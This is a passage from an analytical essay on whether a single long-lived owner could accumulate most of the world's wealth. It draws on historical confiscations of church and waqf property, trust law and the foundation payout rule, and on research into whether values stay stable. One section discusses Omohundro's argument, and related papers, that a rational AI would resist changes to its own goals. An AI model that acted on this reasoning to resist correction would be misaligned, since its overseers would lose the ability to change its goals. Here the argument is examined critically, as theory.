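England and Wales had about 825 monasteries in 1530, according to *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*. Peyton (2020), in *The Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, cites a range of 5 to 16 per cent for the share of England's land they held, while Hare (2003), in *Recycling the Monastic building*, says about a fifth. The often repeated figure of a third is for the whole Church, including bishops, cathedrals and parishes.

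Henry VIII needed money. He had spent his inheritance on wars, and his divorce from Catherine of Aragon had forced him to give up a large French pension to win France as an ally. Taking Church land was also a familiar idea by then. Peyton notes that people had called for it as early as 1410, that Henry and some of his nobles had proposed it in 1524, and that German princes had been seizing monasteries since the 1520s.

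Peyton also finds signs of religious motives. Monks were among the leading critics of the break with Rome, and the Crown closed the friaries too, although friars lived on charity and had little or no property.

In 1535 the Crown surveyed the income of every religious house. It then ordered those with less than £200 a year to close, though many won a reprieve, some by paying a fine. Tens of thousands of people joined revolts in 1536 and 1537. Peyton finds that revolts were more likely where the Crown had closed small houses whose monks had few other options. After the Crown crushed the revolts and executed several abbots, the large monasteries surrendered their property, nominally by choice, and by 1540 no monasteries were left.

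Henry soon sold most of the land he had taken. Heldring and colleagues report that two thirds of it had been sold by 1547 and most of the rest by 1554. The buyers were nobles, royal officials and gentry, who now had a strong interest in keeping it. Even Mary I, who restored Catholicism in the 1550s, had to let them keep it.

### Islamic waqfs

The waqfs whose survival Gwern and Trammell dispute usually consisted of land or buildings. Their income might support a school, a fountain or, in a family waqf, the founder's descendants.

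The economist Timur Kuran has argued that the danger of expropriation made waqfs popular. A ruler could easily confiscate an official's private fortune but was more reluctant to take property that the law treated as sacred. Founders could make themselves the managers, draw a salary and name their children as successors. In exchange for this security, they paid for services that the ruler might otherwise have had to provide.

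Waqfs came to hold a large share of the land in some countries. Kuran cites estimates of half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-nineteenth century, a third of Tunisia's in 1883 and three quarters of Turkey's in 1923. The Turkish figure is hard to reconcile with the Ottoman state's claim to most farmland, and may include land whose tax revenue went to waqfs. But even the lower figures exceed the English Church's share.

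This total was divided among thousands of separate waqfs, each with its own deed and manager. It grew mainly because people founded new waqfs, and a manager usually had no right to merge waqfs or use a waqf's income for a different purpose. Half of a country's farmland could therefore be in perpetual endowments without any one endowment having much power.

The sacred status of waqfs, or Islamic endowments, gave them only partial protection. In the 1470s, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took back a large amount of waqf land, much of which his son later returned. Mahmud II set up a ministry in 1826 that gradually took control of the waqfs' income. France absorbed Algerian waqfs after invading in 1830, and Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952. Alliance magazine blames the decline of waqfs on internal corruption as well as colonial and national governments, and the Yaqeen Institute links it to Westernising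 reforms. These explanations are compatible, since few people will defend an endowment whose managers pocket the income.

### Buddhist monasteries in China and Japan

Monasteries in Tang China (618–907) grew through gifts, land purchases and lending. Monks and nuns were exempt from the taxes and labour service that laypeople owed, so a family could shelter an estate by putting it in a monastery's name, much as English tenants did. Some monasteries ran "inexhaustible treasuries", which lent out donations so that the fund would never run down. Emperor Xuanzong closed the most famous one, in the capital, Chang'an, in 713.

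Around the same time, an official complained that the Buddhists had seven or eight tenths of the empire's wealth. He was surely exaggerating, but nobody knows the true share. In 845 Emperor Wuzong reported that he had destroyed 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller shrines, returned 260,500 monks and nuns to the tax rolls and seized 150,000 slaves. He also gave a figure for confiscated land, but the usual reading of it exceeds the total farmland in the empire's earlier records, so that reading can't be right.

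Wuzong was short of money after years of war and had his officials melt down bronze statues for coins. He was also a devoted Daoist who disliked foreign religions, and he suppressed the small Christian and Zoroastrian communities as well. He died the next year, and his successor let monasteries reopen, but they never fully regained their former position. Other Chinese emperors carried out similar purges in 446, 574 and 955.

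The great Japanese temples were better protected because they had armed followers as well as tax-exempt estates. One of them, Kofukuji, largely controlled the province of Yamato for centuries. But their armed followers also made the temples military rivals to Japan's warlords. Oda Nobunaga burned the temple complex on Mount Hiei in 1571 and fought another Buddhist sect for ten years until its headquarters surrendered in 1580. His successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, surveyed the country's land and left Kofukuji and its associated shrine with about 5 per cent of Yamato's assessed harvest. Later rulers protected many temples but granted them less land, and used the temples to register the population.

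### Limits on trusts and accumulation

Since the seventeenth century, English law has also limited how long private owners can control property after they die. Dukeminier and Krier (2003), in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, call the rule against perpetuities the main such limit for more than two centuries. Under the traditional rule, a future gift is valid only if it is certain from the start that, within 21 years of the death of some person alive when the gift was made, either someone will become entitled to it or it will fail.

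For example, suppose a man with two children and no grandchildren dies and leaves his house to his first grandchild to reach 21. The gift is valid, because any grandchild who reaches 21 must do so within 21 years of the death of the man's children. If he had chosen 25, the gift would have been void, because both children might die soon after a baby was born, more than 21 years before the baby turned 25, and even a remote chance of this is enough to void the gift.

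A founder could extend the period by measuring it from the death of the last survivor among a group of babies, which usually allows about a century. Wellington Burt's 92-year trust used almost exactly this method. If one of the people whose lives measured the period never died, the period would never end. An ageless owner would have little need of such a trust, because the rule restricts gifts to future owners, and such an owner could keep the property.

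The rule did not stop trusts from reinvesting all their income. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about £600,000 to accumulate until all of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living had died. The last of them died 59 years later. At 5 per cent a year, the money would have grown to about £11 million by then, and some people at the time expected much more. The courts upheld the will, but Parliament passed the Accumulations Act of 1800 to stop others from copying it. The Act generally limited accumulation after the founder's death to 21 years, or to the childhood of a beneficiary. It did not apply to Thellusson's trust, which lost so much to lawsuits and poor management that his heirs received little more than he had left.

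Parliament therefore acted against a fortune that had been forecast but did not yet exist. Pennsylvania's courts similarly acted against Jonathan Holdeen's thousand-year trusts long before the trusts were large enough to threaten anyone.

After independence, many American states banned charitable trusts altogether. Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* (2022) explains that legislators revoked an English statute on such trusts partly because it gave the Church of England a role in supervising them. Charitable trusts later became legal nationwide, and charities are now largely exempt from the rule against perpetuities.

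### The American payout rule

In 1969 Congress required private foundations to give away a minimum share of their assets each year. The rate was 6 per cent at first and has been 5 per cent since 1976. Mintz and Hagle, in *Perpetuity or Bust*, describe it as a political compromise meant to let foundations keep their real value forever. Senator Albert Gore Sr. also proposed closing every foundation after 25 years, but the Senate rejected the idea, and Congress has not seriously considered a limit on their lifespans since.

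The payout rule still makes it hard for a foundation to gain a larger share of the country's wealth. If its investments earn 5 per cent after inflation and it pays out 5 per cent, its real value stays the same. If the economy grows at 3 per cent, the foundation's share of all wealth halves about every 23 years and falls by 95 per cent in a century. To keep its share, it would have to earn about 8 per cent. New donations can offset the decline for foundations as a group, but a foundation whose donor has died usually gets none.

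Foundations are also free to give away more than the minimum. Mintz and Hagle cite a study in which a foundation that paid out 5 per cent a year from 1950 would, by 1968, have been spending more each year than one that paid out 6 per cent. Even so, more foundations are deciding to spend everything by a set date. The largest is the Gates Foundation, which plans to close in 2045.

### The return of perpetual trusts

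The limits on private family trusts have become much weaker. Dukeminier and Krier counted at least 17 American jurisdictions that had abolished the rule against perpetuities for perpetual or near-perpetual trusts by 2003. They attribute this mainly to a federal tax on transfers that skip a generation. Congress introduced the tax's modern form in 1986 with an exemption of $1 million per person, which has risen to $15 million in 2026. Money placed in a trust under the exemption can avoid federal gift and estate taxes for as long as the trust lasts. A trust that never has to end is therefore very valuable, since a family that pays a 40 per cent tax on its fortune six times loses 95 per cent of it.

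States then competed for trust business. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that by 2003, about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule and did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. South Dakota, which abolished its rule in 1983, held about $360 billion in trust by 2021, more than four times as much as a decade earlier, though not all of it was in perpetual family trusts, which lawyers call dynasty trusts. In 2022, Florida raised its limit on how long a trust can last from 360 years to 1,000.

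England has also loosened its limits on private trusts. Since 2010, new ones have been able to last 125 years and accumulate income throughout, while a charity can generally accumulate income for only 21 years. In the United States, a family trust in South Dakota can reinvest all its income, while a foundation has to pay out 5 per cent of its assets each year. Both countries therefore restrict accumulation by charities more than accumulation by family trusts.

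The repeal might not last. In 2014, Sitkoff and Steven Horowitz pointed out that nine state constitutions prohibit perpetuities, including those of five states whose legislatures had allowed perpetual trusts. A court could strike down those five states' trust laws, and a future Congress could limit how long the tax exemption lasts.

### Should the dead control property?

The French economist and minister Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot wrote in 1757 that governments had every right to abolish old foundations that had stopped being useful. If everyone who had ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, people would have to knock the tombs down to find land to farm. France's revolutionary assembly took over the Church's land in 1789, after Turgot's death.

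Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no generation's debts or laws should bind people for longer than that. John Stuart Mill thought the state should carry out the instructions of an endowment's founder for a reasonable period and then be free to redirect the money, since nobody can know what will be useful centuries later. But he also valued endowments because they could support ideas and forms of education that neither the government nor the public would pay for.

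Defenders of perpetual foundations make a similar point about variety. They also argue that future problems may be worse than today's, and that donors who wanted to help later generations deserve to have their wishes respected. Critics reply that future donors will probably be richer, that early spending can stop some problems from growing, and that a permanent foundation is accountable to nobody.

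Klausner (2003), in *When Time Isn't Money*, rejects one common argument for faster spending, that charity today is worth more than charity later simply because it comes sooner. At the 15 per cent discount rate some consultants had proposed, providing three soup kitchen meals a day for a year, 48 years from now, would be worth only one and a half meals today. Klausner sees no reason to value hungry people so much less because they live later, though he accepts a limit to how much one generation should give up for another.

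Klausner's argument supports saving for future people, which doesn't require obeying a dead founder's instructions. Trustees could save the money and let each generation decide how to use it. Mill's objection is weaker if the founder is still alive and can learn from events. But the feudal lords' complaint against mortmain applies fully to an ageless owner, because land that such an owner acquires may never change hands again.

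### Does a larger fortune face a larger risk?

Gwern argues that fortunes that get too big attract predators and become corrupt, and that one the size of a country will be about as likely to fail as a country. His examples include the English Church and the Japanese monasteries.

Trammell is unsure whether larger funds are more likely to have their assets seized. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, he accepts that the risk may grow with a fund's size, but says that a large fund can also spend more on protecting itself. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggests that a fund could split in two whenever it reached a certain size. Trammell has also pointed to pogroms as evidence that people without great fortunes lose their property too. Gwern replies that such cases are hardly comparable, because the poor have so little to take.

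An owner's chance of coming to hold half of all wealth depends heavily on whether its risk of losing everything rises with its share. Suppose an owner starts with 9 per cent of all wealth and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. It would need about 230 years to reach half. If its risk of losing everything stays at 0.1 per cent a year, it has about a 79 per cent chance of getting there. That chance falls to about 1 in 500 if the yearly risk also rises by one percentage point for every tenth of all wealth it holds.

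| Owners | Share at or near their height | One decision-maker? | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Church | 20–30% of land | Only in part | Licences from 1279; seizure of the monasteries, 1536–40 |
| Waqfs | A third of farmland in Tunisia, half in Algeria | No | State control, colonial rule and abolition |
| Tang monasteries | Unknown | No | Repeated purges, above all in 845 |
| Japanese temples | Control of a province in one case | Within each temple | Defeat by warlords, then smaller land grants |
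| American foundations | Roughly 1% of household wealth | No | Payout rule of 1969 |

The English Church's history is good evidence that the risk does not rise so steeply. An owner with a quarter of all wealth would face a yearly risk of 2.6 per cent, and at that rate the Church could hardly have kept a quarter of the land for 450 years. If the risk rose only a fifth as fast, the Church's survival would be lucky but plausible, and the owner in the example would have about a 1 in 4 chance of reaching half of all wealth. But the Church is famous partly because it lasted, so its record may make large owners look safer than they are.

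Its share was also stable, and a visibly growing share might alarm people sooner. Thellusson's will shows how soon lawmakers can react. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, guesses that governments would almost certainly outlaw patient foundations that tried to accumulate as much wealth as simple extrapolation implies. In reply to Bouchard's general case, Trammell says patience can be worthwhile despite a significant yearly risk of expropriation. That may be true for a donor who wants to do the most good on average, but it gives little support to the idea that one owner could come to hold most of the world's wealth.

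Rulers rarely seized property only because its owner was rich. Henry VIII started with the poorest monasteries and also closed friaries that owned almost nothing, but at first he left most of the bishops' land alone. Most Oxford and Cambridge colleges also survived. Burrows's *The US Endowment Crisis and Tudor Oligarchs* describes one exception, a Benedictine college in Oxford that the Crown seized in 1545 and a rich official refounded ten years later as Trinity College. Burrows thinks the colleges fared better because Tudor England valued universities more than monks loyal to Rome. Henry and Wuzong both needed money, and both chose owners who had lost favour and could not defend themselves.

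Recent American tax policy does depend on the size of an endowment. In 2025 Congress raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4 per cent to as much as 8 per cent, with the highest rate for the largest endowments per student. The House of Representatives also voted to tax the largest foundations at 10 per cent, but the final law left this out. Such taxes are much milder than expropriation, but a 10 per cent tax on a 6 per cent return takes 0.6 percentage points a year, so it could remove most of an owner's advantage if that advantage is one point a year.

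Splitting a fortune offers less protection than Wiblin's suggestion implies. England's monasteries were already hundreds of separate owners, and Henry VIII took them all because they were the same kind of institution. Funds in different countries are safer, but they would be harder to direct as one. A fortune divided among thousands of independent owners, like the waqfs of Algeria, gives no single agent outsized power.

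## Whether one mind could keep the same values for centuries

Splitting a fortune or moving it abroad may protect an owner from governments, but the owner's goals could still change. Premise 2 is that the agent's final goals stay the same throughout, which could mean 1,400 years in the slow accumulation described earlier. No human mind has lasted even a tenth as long, so the case for the premise relies on theory about rational agents, while most of the case against it comes from evidence about people.

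### Why a rational agent would protect its goals

An agent chooses its actions by how well they serve its present goals. Some of those actions affect what it will want later, and a future self with different goals will pursue those instead. That future self would serve the present goals less well, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known statement of this argument, about AI systems that can rewrite their own software. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he writes that a system that changed its goals in the wrong way would cause a catastrophe from its present point of view. A lecture transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them.

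Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the goal itself, such as maximizing the time its stored goal is set to zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it expects never to need. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even where revenge would set back its other goals, and show this desire to its rivals to deter them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) develops the last kind of case, where an agent changes its goals because of how others will then treat it. An agent that spends centuries bargaining with powerful rivals could meet many such cases.

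Intelligence alone would not make an agent change its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine built to make paperclips that considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce, so it would decide against switching.

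Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both what to do and what goals to have at the next step. One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can rewrite its goal, so that every position counts as a complete success. Suppose it gets one point per win, expects to win half its games, and gives each game 99 per cent of the weight of the one before. Its expected wins are then worth 50 points in total. What it does about the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

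- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goals it will have then. Rewriting its goal is worth 100 points, so it does that.
- An "ignorant" agent does not foresee that new goals would change its behaviour. It is indifferent, and might rewrite its goal by accident.
- A "realistic" agent foresees that it would stop trying to win and scores that future by its present goal. The rewrite is worth close to nothing, so it leaves its goal alone.

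Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent only changes itself in ways that are harmless by its original goals. The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent's goal is a formula separate from its beliefs, whereas people's values seem to be mixed up with what they know. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action will alter it and has no wish to improve its goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent, if designed to learn better goals over time, would want to rewrite itself to stop learning.

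Even for ideal agents, the pressure to preserve goals may be weak. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random, and finds only that the odds of it keeping them are better than chance. There are also clear counterexamples, such as an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button will make it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one restores the original desire. The agent's best plan is to press the left button and let its goal change.

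Southan, Ward and Semler raise a different objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that dropping one is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a view on which someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can become consistent by intending the means, dropping the end, or no longer believing that the means are necessary. If dropping the end is always allowed, an agent can drop its goal without ever failing to pursue a goal it has.

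A critic in an online discussion of the paper uses one of its own examples to object. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. One of the paper's co-authors answers that Marian can foresee that the wall will stay unpainted and still regard this as irrelevant, because by then painting it will no longer be her goal.

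The two sides disagree about what it means to have a goal, and agents that fit either view seem possible. But an agent that saves now for a purpose 300 years away must already care whether that purpose succeeds. If it thinks failure would not matter once it stopped caring, it could rationally drop the goal, but it would also have much less reason to save.

### The Russian who binds his older self

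People can foresee a change in their values and try to prevent it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and to regard the man he becomes if he loses his ideals as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that he cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to a young man who no longer exists.

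The young man is behaving rationally by his own standards. One theory of self-interest would require him to give his future conservative values the same weight as his present ones. Parfit rejects it because the young man would have to weigh ideals he finds contemptible equally with ideals he accepts. But the plan makes sense only if he expects to be corrupted, since someone who expects to grow wiser should trust their later values more. Parfit sees no general reason to expect corruption rather than wisdom, and admits that it may be arrogant to assume that one's present values are the right ones.

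Binding one's later self is more arrogant over longer periods. The Russian sets his judgement at perhaps 25 against his judgement at 45. An agent that binds itself at 50 for the next thousand years gives the final say to a self with about a twentieth of the experience it will eventually have.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues that the example breaks Parfit's own rules. If one self cannot make promises on behalf of another, the young man has no right to sign away land that a later self will inherit. The wife has also had some twenty years to change, so she may no longer be the person who promised. The husband has kept many of his memories and traits along with his old plans, which may give him some right to release her after all.

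Beck's point about the wife raises a practical difficulty for any long-lived agent, which needs somebody or something to enforce the binding, and that enforcer's values must not drift either. The Russian needs his wife to hold firm only until the peasants have the land, but a saver needs an enforcer for as long as it is saving.

Parfit's account of identity also gives an ageless person a reason to be impatient. Memories, intentions and character traits connect a person to their future self, and these connections are much weaker after forty years than after one. Parfit argues that it is not irrational to care less about one's distant future for that reason. If an ageless person's concern fell by 1 per cent a year as the connections weakened, their discount rate would rise by a percentage point, enough to cancel the whole lead in the worked example of patient saving. Some Kantian philosophers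 reply that people have good practical reasons to set such a theory aside when they deliberate. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) argues that these replies fail.

An agent may care less about its own future interests as its connections to its future self weaken, but this gives it no reason to discount goals outside itself. Parfit, for example, imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, and wanting it saved whether or not he goes on caring about it. However, if someone with this goal later decides that Venice is not worth saving, Parfit finds it plausible that they can rationally ignore the old desire and stop contributing.

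### The Makropulos dilemma

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that nobody has good reason to want to live for ever. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for 300 years because her father gave her an elixir of life. She has become bored and cold, and she eventually refuses another dose and dies.

Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Someone who wants to finish a novel has one. A wish to be free of toothache is different, because it matters only if the person is going to be alive anyway. The argument runs roughly as follows:

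1. A person has a reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if the same person lives it and if it serves the aims for which they want it.
3. Over an endless life, the person's character either stays fixed or changes.
4. If it stays fixed, everything that could matter to someone with that character will eventually have happened, and their categorical desires will run out.
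5. If it changes enough to prevent this, the later life may no longer serve the aims that made them want it.
6. Either way, an endless life is not worth wanting.

In *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer answers step 4 by distinguishing pleasures that people exhaust from those they can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may never want to do it again, but people return to good food, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives. A suitable mixture of these might never become dull. He answers step 5 by observing that people's characters also change a great deal in an ordinary life, and that this does not make them wish they had died young. If the changes come from experience and reflection, a person can look forward to them.

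Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. Some people with unusual psychological traits might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to count on being one of them.

Fischer's replies make an endless life look more attractive, but they give little support to the idea that an ageless person would gain power. That idea depends on the person having one large aim they never tire of. A person who lives for music and good dinners will soon have enough money, like Ramsey's families at bliss, and a person who stays interested by acquiring new aims does not have stable values.

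The dilemma also applies only to minds that get bored. Williams was writing about human beings, and a mind that never got bored could keep a fixed character indefinitely. A human mind would get bored after a long but finite time. Elina lost interest after about three centuries, and nobody knows whether a real person would take more or less time.

### Values that nobody can assess beforehand

The goal-preservation argument assumes that agents can tell which experiences would change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people often can't. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, some change what people care about most, and having a first child may do both.

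Paul illustrates the difficulty with an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they are vampires now, and they say you can't understand until you become one too. In standard decision theory, you would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Paul argues that you cannot do this, because you don't know what being a vampire would be like for you, and because it is unclear whether your present preferences or your later ones should count. She suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be.

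Some philosophers think ordinary decision theory can handle choices that might change a person's values. Richard Pettigrew argues that people can be uncertain about their future values just as they are about other facts, and can use evidence from people who have already made the choice. This would help an agent that wanted to keep its goals, because it could check how many committed savers stopped saving after they had children without needing to know what parenthood felt like. But a 600-year-old agent would have few others of its age to learn from.

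An ageless agent that refused every experience that seemed risky would still face wars, bereavements and new technologies. If an ageless person went through one transforming experience every 40 years, each with a 10 per cent chance of changing their main goal, the chance of that goal surviving 1,000 years would be about 7 per cent.

People also change their values on purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a student who finds classical music dull but takes a music course because she wants to love it. She can't yet see most of what makes the music valuable, so she acts on a reason she only partly grasps.

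A defender of goal preservation could say that the student already has a deeper goal, such as living a richer life, and that the course is a means to it. Callard rejects this kind of explanation. She distinguishes aspirants, who expect a new value to correct the ones they started with, from people who shape themselves to fit values they already have. If she is right, a rational person can have an ongoing reason to let their final goals change. Even if the defender is right about the deeper goal, it may be stable but is too vague to constrain much of what the person will want in 300 years.

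### What psychologists have measured

Personality becomes more stable as people get older. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies that tested the same people more than once. They measured stability by a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to others and 0 if earlier positions don't predict later ones. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at age 30, and about 0.74 between 50 and 70.

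Personality traits are much less stable over longer intervals. Rodica Damian and colleagues (2019) tested 1,795 Americans in high school and again 50 years later, and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the two sets of trait scores. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) compared teachers' ratings of Scottish 14-year-olds with ratings of 174 of the same people at 77. In the simplest analysis, none of the six traits showed significant stability. This is partly because different people did the ratings at each age. A more complex analysis that allowed for this found some stability in one trait, steadiness of mood.

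If a correlation of 0.3 over 50 years kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 0.0007 after 300 years. But many psychologists think part of personality is constant, in which case the correlation would level off above zero. No study is long enough to show which happens. Both long studies also started with teenagers, so they are weak evidence about someone who stops ageing at 50 with settled habits.

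These studies measure traits such as conscientiousness, and a conscientious person can work for almost any goal. Direct evidence on values covers shorter periods. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) surveyed almost 4,000 New Zealanders over three years and found that their values were highly stable, but three years is a small part of a lifetime.

Religious affiliation is closer to a final goal, though some people change it without changing much else. In a survey of nearly 37,000 American adults in 2023 and 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 35 per cent had left the religion of their childhood. If people left at a constant rate over an average of 30 adult years, that rate would be about 1.4 per cent a year, and only about 1 or 2 per cent of people would keep the same affiliation for 300 years. People mostly switch when they are young, so the rate for older adults is probably lower.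 The 1.4 per cent rate is far below the 10 per cent a year in Dickens's estimate for individual donors, perhaps because it is easier to stop giving money than to leave a religion.

People also seem to be poor at predicting how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected their personalities, values and tastes to change less than people ten years older remembered theirs changing. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end-of-history illusion. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

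The gap might arise because people overestimate how much they have changed. To check, the researchers looked at about 3,800 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, roughly ten years apart. They had changed about as much as people in the main study remembered changing, and more than people predicted they would. This supports the idea that people underestimate how much their personalities will change, but the check did not cover values.

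The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition to her at 5 out of 10, and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, so the researchers would record a prediction of no change, even though she expects her rating to change by two points. People may therefore be less naive than the study suggests. But an agent that knows it will change, and doesn't know how, would still find it hard to guard against the change.

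### Would reflection lead to the same values?

An agent's values can change through mistakes or accidents, or through careful thought. If careful thinkers tend to reach the same conclusions, a long-lived agent's values might change a good deal in its first centuries and then stay the same. If they don't, the values an agent ends up with depend on the values it started with.

C. S. Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, and collected quotations from many cultures to show how much their moral teachings share. In an essay on Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith considers what would follow if there were a moral truth that every clear-sighted mind would recognise. Carlsmith leans against this view but does not dismiss it. He thinks the strongest objection is that it is hard to see how anyone could come to know such truths, though mathematics raises a similar puzzle.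 Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people who knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs.

Shared teachings are weak evidence for this, because all human cultures consist of people with similar needs who have to live together. An agent that needs nobody's cooperation might not be drawn to the same values. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that someone's values could be repellent yet perfectly coherent, as with an emperor who wants above all to torture people. He could reflect forever without finding a mistake by his own standards, and the same is true of Häggström's paperclip machine.

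Professional philosophers have not yet converged on ethics. In a 2020 survey run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. Support was split fairly evenly among the three main families of ethical theory. But each of these philosophers had been thinking for decades at most, and a few more centuries of thought might resolve some of their disagreements.

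Reflection could also keep changing an agent's values without ever settling them. In each century, the agent might approve of the views it will hold in the next, yet by the tenth century hold views that would have horrified it in the first.

If reflective agents converge on similar values, it matters less which of them becomes powerful, because their rivals would want much the same things. The agents might also conclude that nobody should hold so much power. If they do not converge, an agent that protects the values it happened to start with also keeps the mistakes in them.

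An agent can start saving before it knows its final values, since money is useful for almost any goal. If it trusts its own reflection to improve its values, it can save for a later self whose aims it cannot yet name. An agent that expects its values to be corrupted should sign away its wealth while it still has its ideals, as the young Russian nobleman does in Derek Parfit's example.

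## Whether an institution can keep its founder's purpose

A person who signs away their wealth to protect it from their later self has to give it to somebody, and a purpose that takes centuries needs an institution. An institution acts through people who can change their minds, even though it has no mind of its own, and it has to replace all of them every few decades. Sociologists have described several ways the original purpose can disappear.

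### How organisations outlive their aims

The best-known argument that institutions drift from their purpose is the "iron law of oligarchy", which the sociologist Robert Michels proposed in 1911. Drochon (2020), in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, sets out his reasoning. A large organisation can't put every decision to its members, so it needs full-time leaders. These leaders know more than the members, control the organisation's newspapers and get better at making speeches, which makes them hard to remove. They also depend on the organisation for their living, so they start to put its survival ahead of its aims.

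Michels's main case was the German Social Democratic Party, which was officially committed to revolution and, in theory, run democratically. Many of its officials were former workers whose salaried posts gave them a middle-class life. When war came in 1914, the party voted to fund it, against its own ideology. Michels thought the party had become an end in itself and would not risk its existence by defying the state.

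Max Weber, Michels's mentor, doubted much of this as soon as he read the book. Leaders can be more radical than their members, and Drochon notes that many ordinary Social Democrats wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, so the party's moderate leaders may have been doing what its members wanted. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) calls the law "seriously flawed". It also has exceptions, such as the American printers' union, where two internal parties regularly voted each other out of office.

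Only the part about survival applies to a perpetual trust, since a trust never claimed to be democratic. Leaders who care mostly about keeping an institution going will build up reserves and resist closing it. They may accumulate more wealth than leaders devoted to the founder's purpose, who would have a reason to spend it. An institution could then become very powerful without its founder's values influencing what it does.

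Rules can also replace an institution's aims without anyone being selfish. Merton (1957) argues in *Social Theory and Social Structure* that a bureaucracy works only if its officials follow rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel strongly about the rules. These feelings are often stronger than the work requires, which provides a margin of safety. Eventually officials treat following the rules as an end in itself.

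Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American ship with an American expedition. If the rule was meant to ensure that new citizens had real ties to the country, it excluded someone whose ties were unusually strong.

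Outside interests can take over part of an organisation in exchange for leaving the rest alone. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor region with dams, electricity and better farming. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied it for *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). One of its first three directors, the university president Harcourt Morgan, "spoke for farm owners", according to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*. The TVA had promised to work through local institutions, and it left much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby for better-off farmers.

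Selznick found that the programme did little for tenants and Black farmers. The TVA also gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and sided with the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies. In return, local farm leaders supported its electricity programme. Selznick called this cooptation, in which an organisation brings possible opponents into its decisions to protect itself, and they then change what it does.

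Colignon (1997), in *Power Plays*, disputes Selznick's account of how the TVA developed. According to Parker-Gwin's review, Colignon thinks Selznick portrayed the process as gradual evolution, when political conflict during the New Deal had shaped the organisation from the start. On either account, the TVA's aims depended on who had the power to obstruct it. An owner with a large share of the world's wealth would also need other people's tolerance. If it gained that tolerance by giving them a say in its decisions, it would satisfy premise 5 but satisfy premise 2 less fully.

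### When the mission is complete

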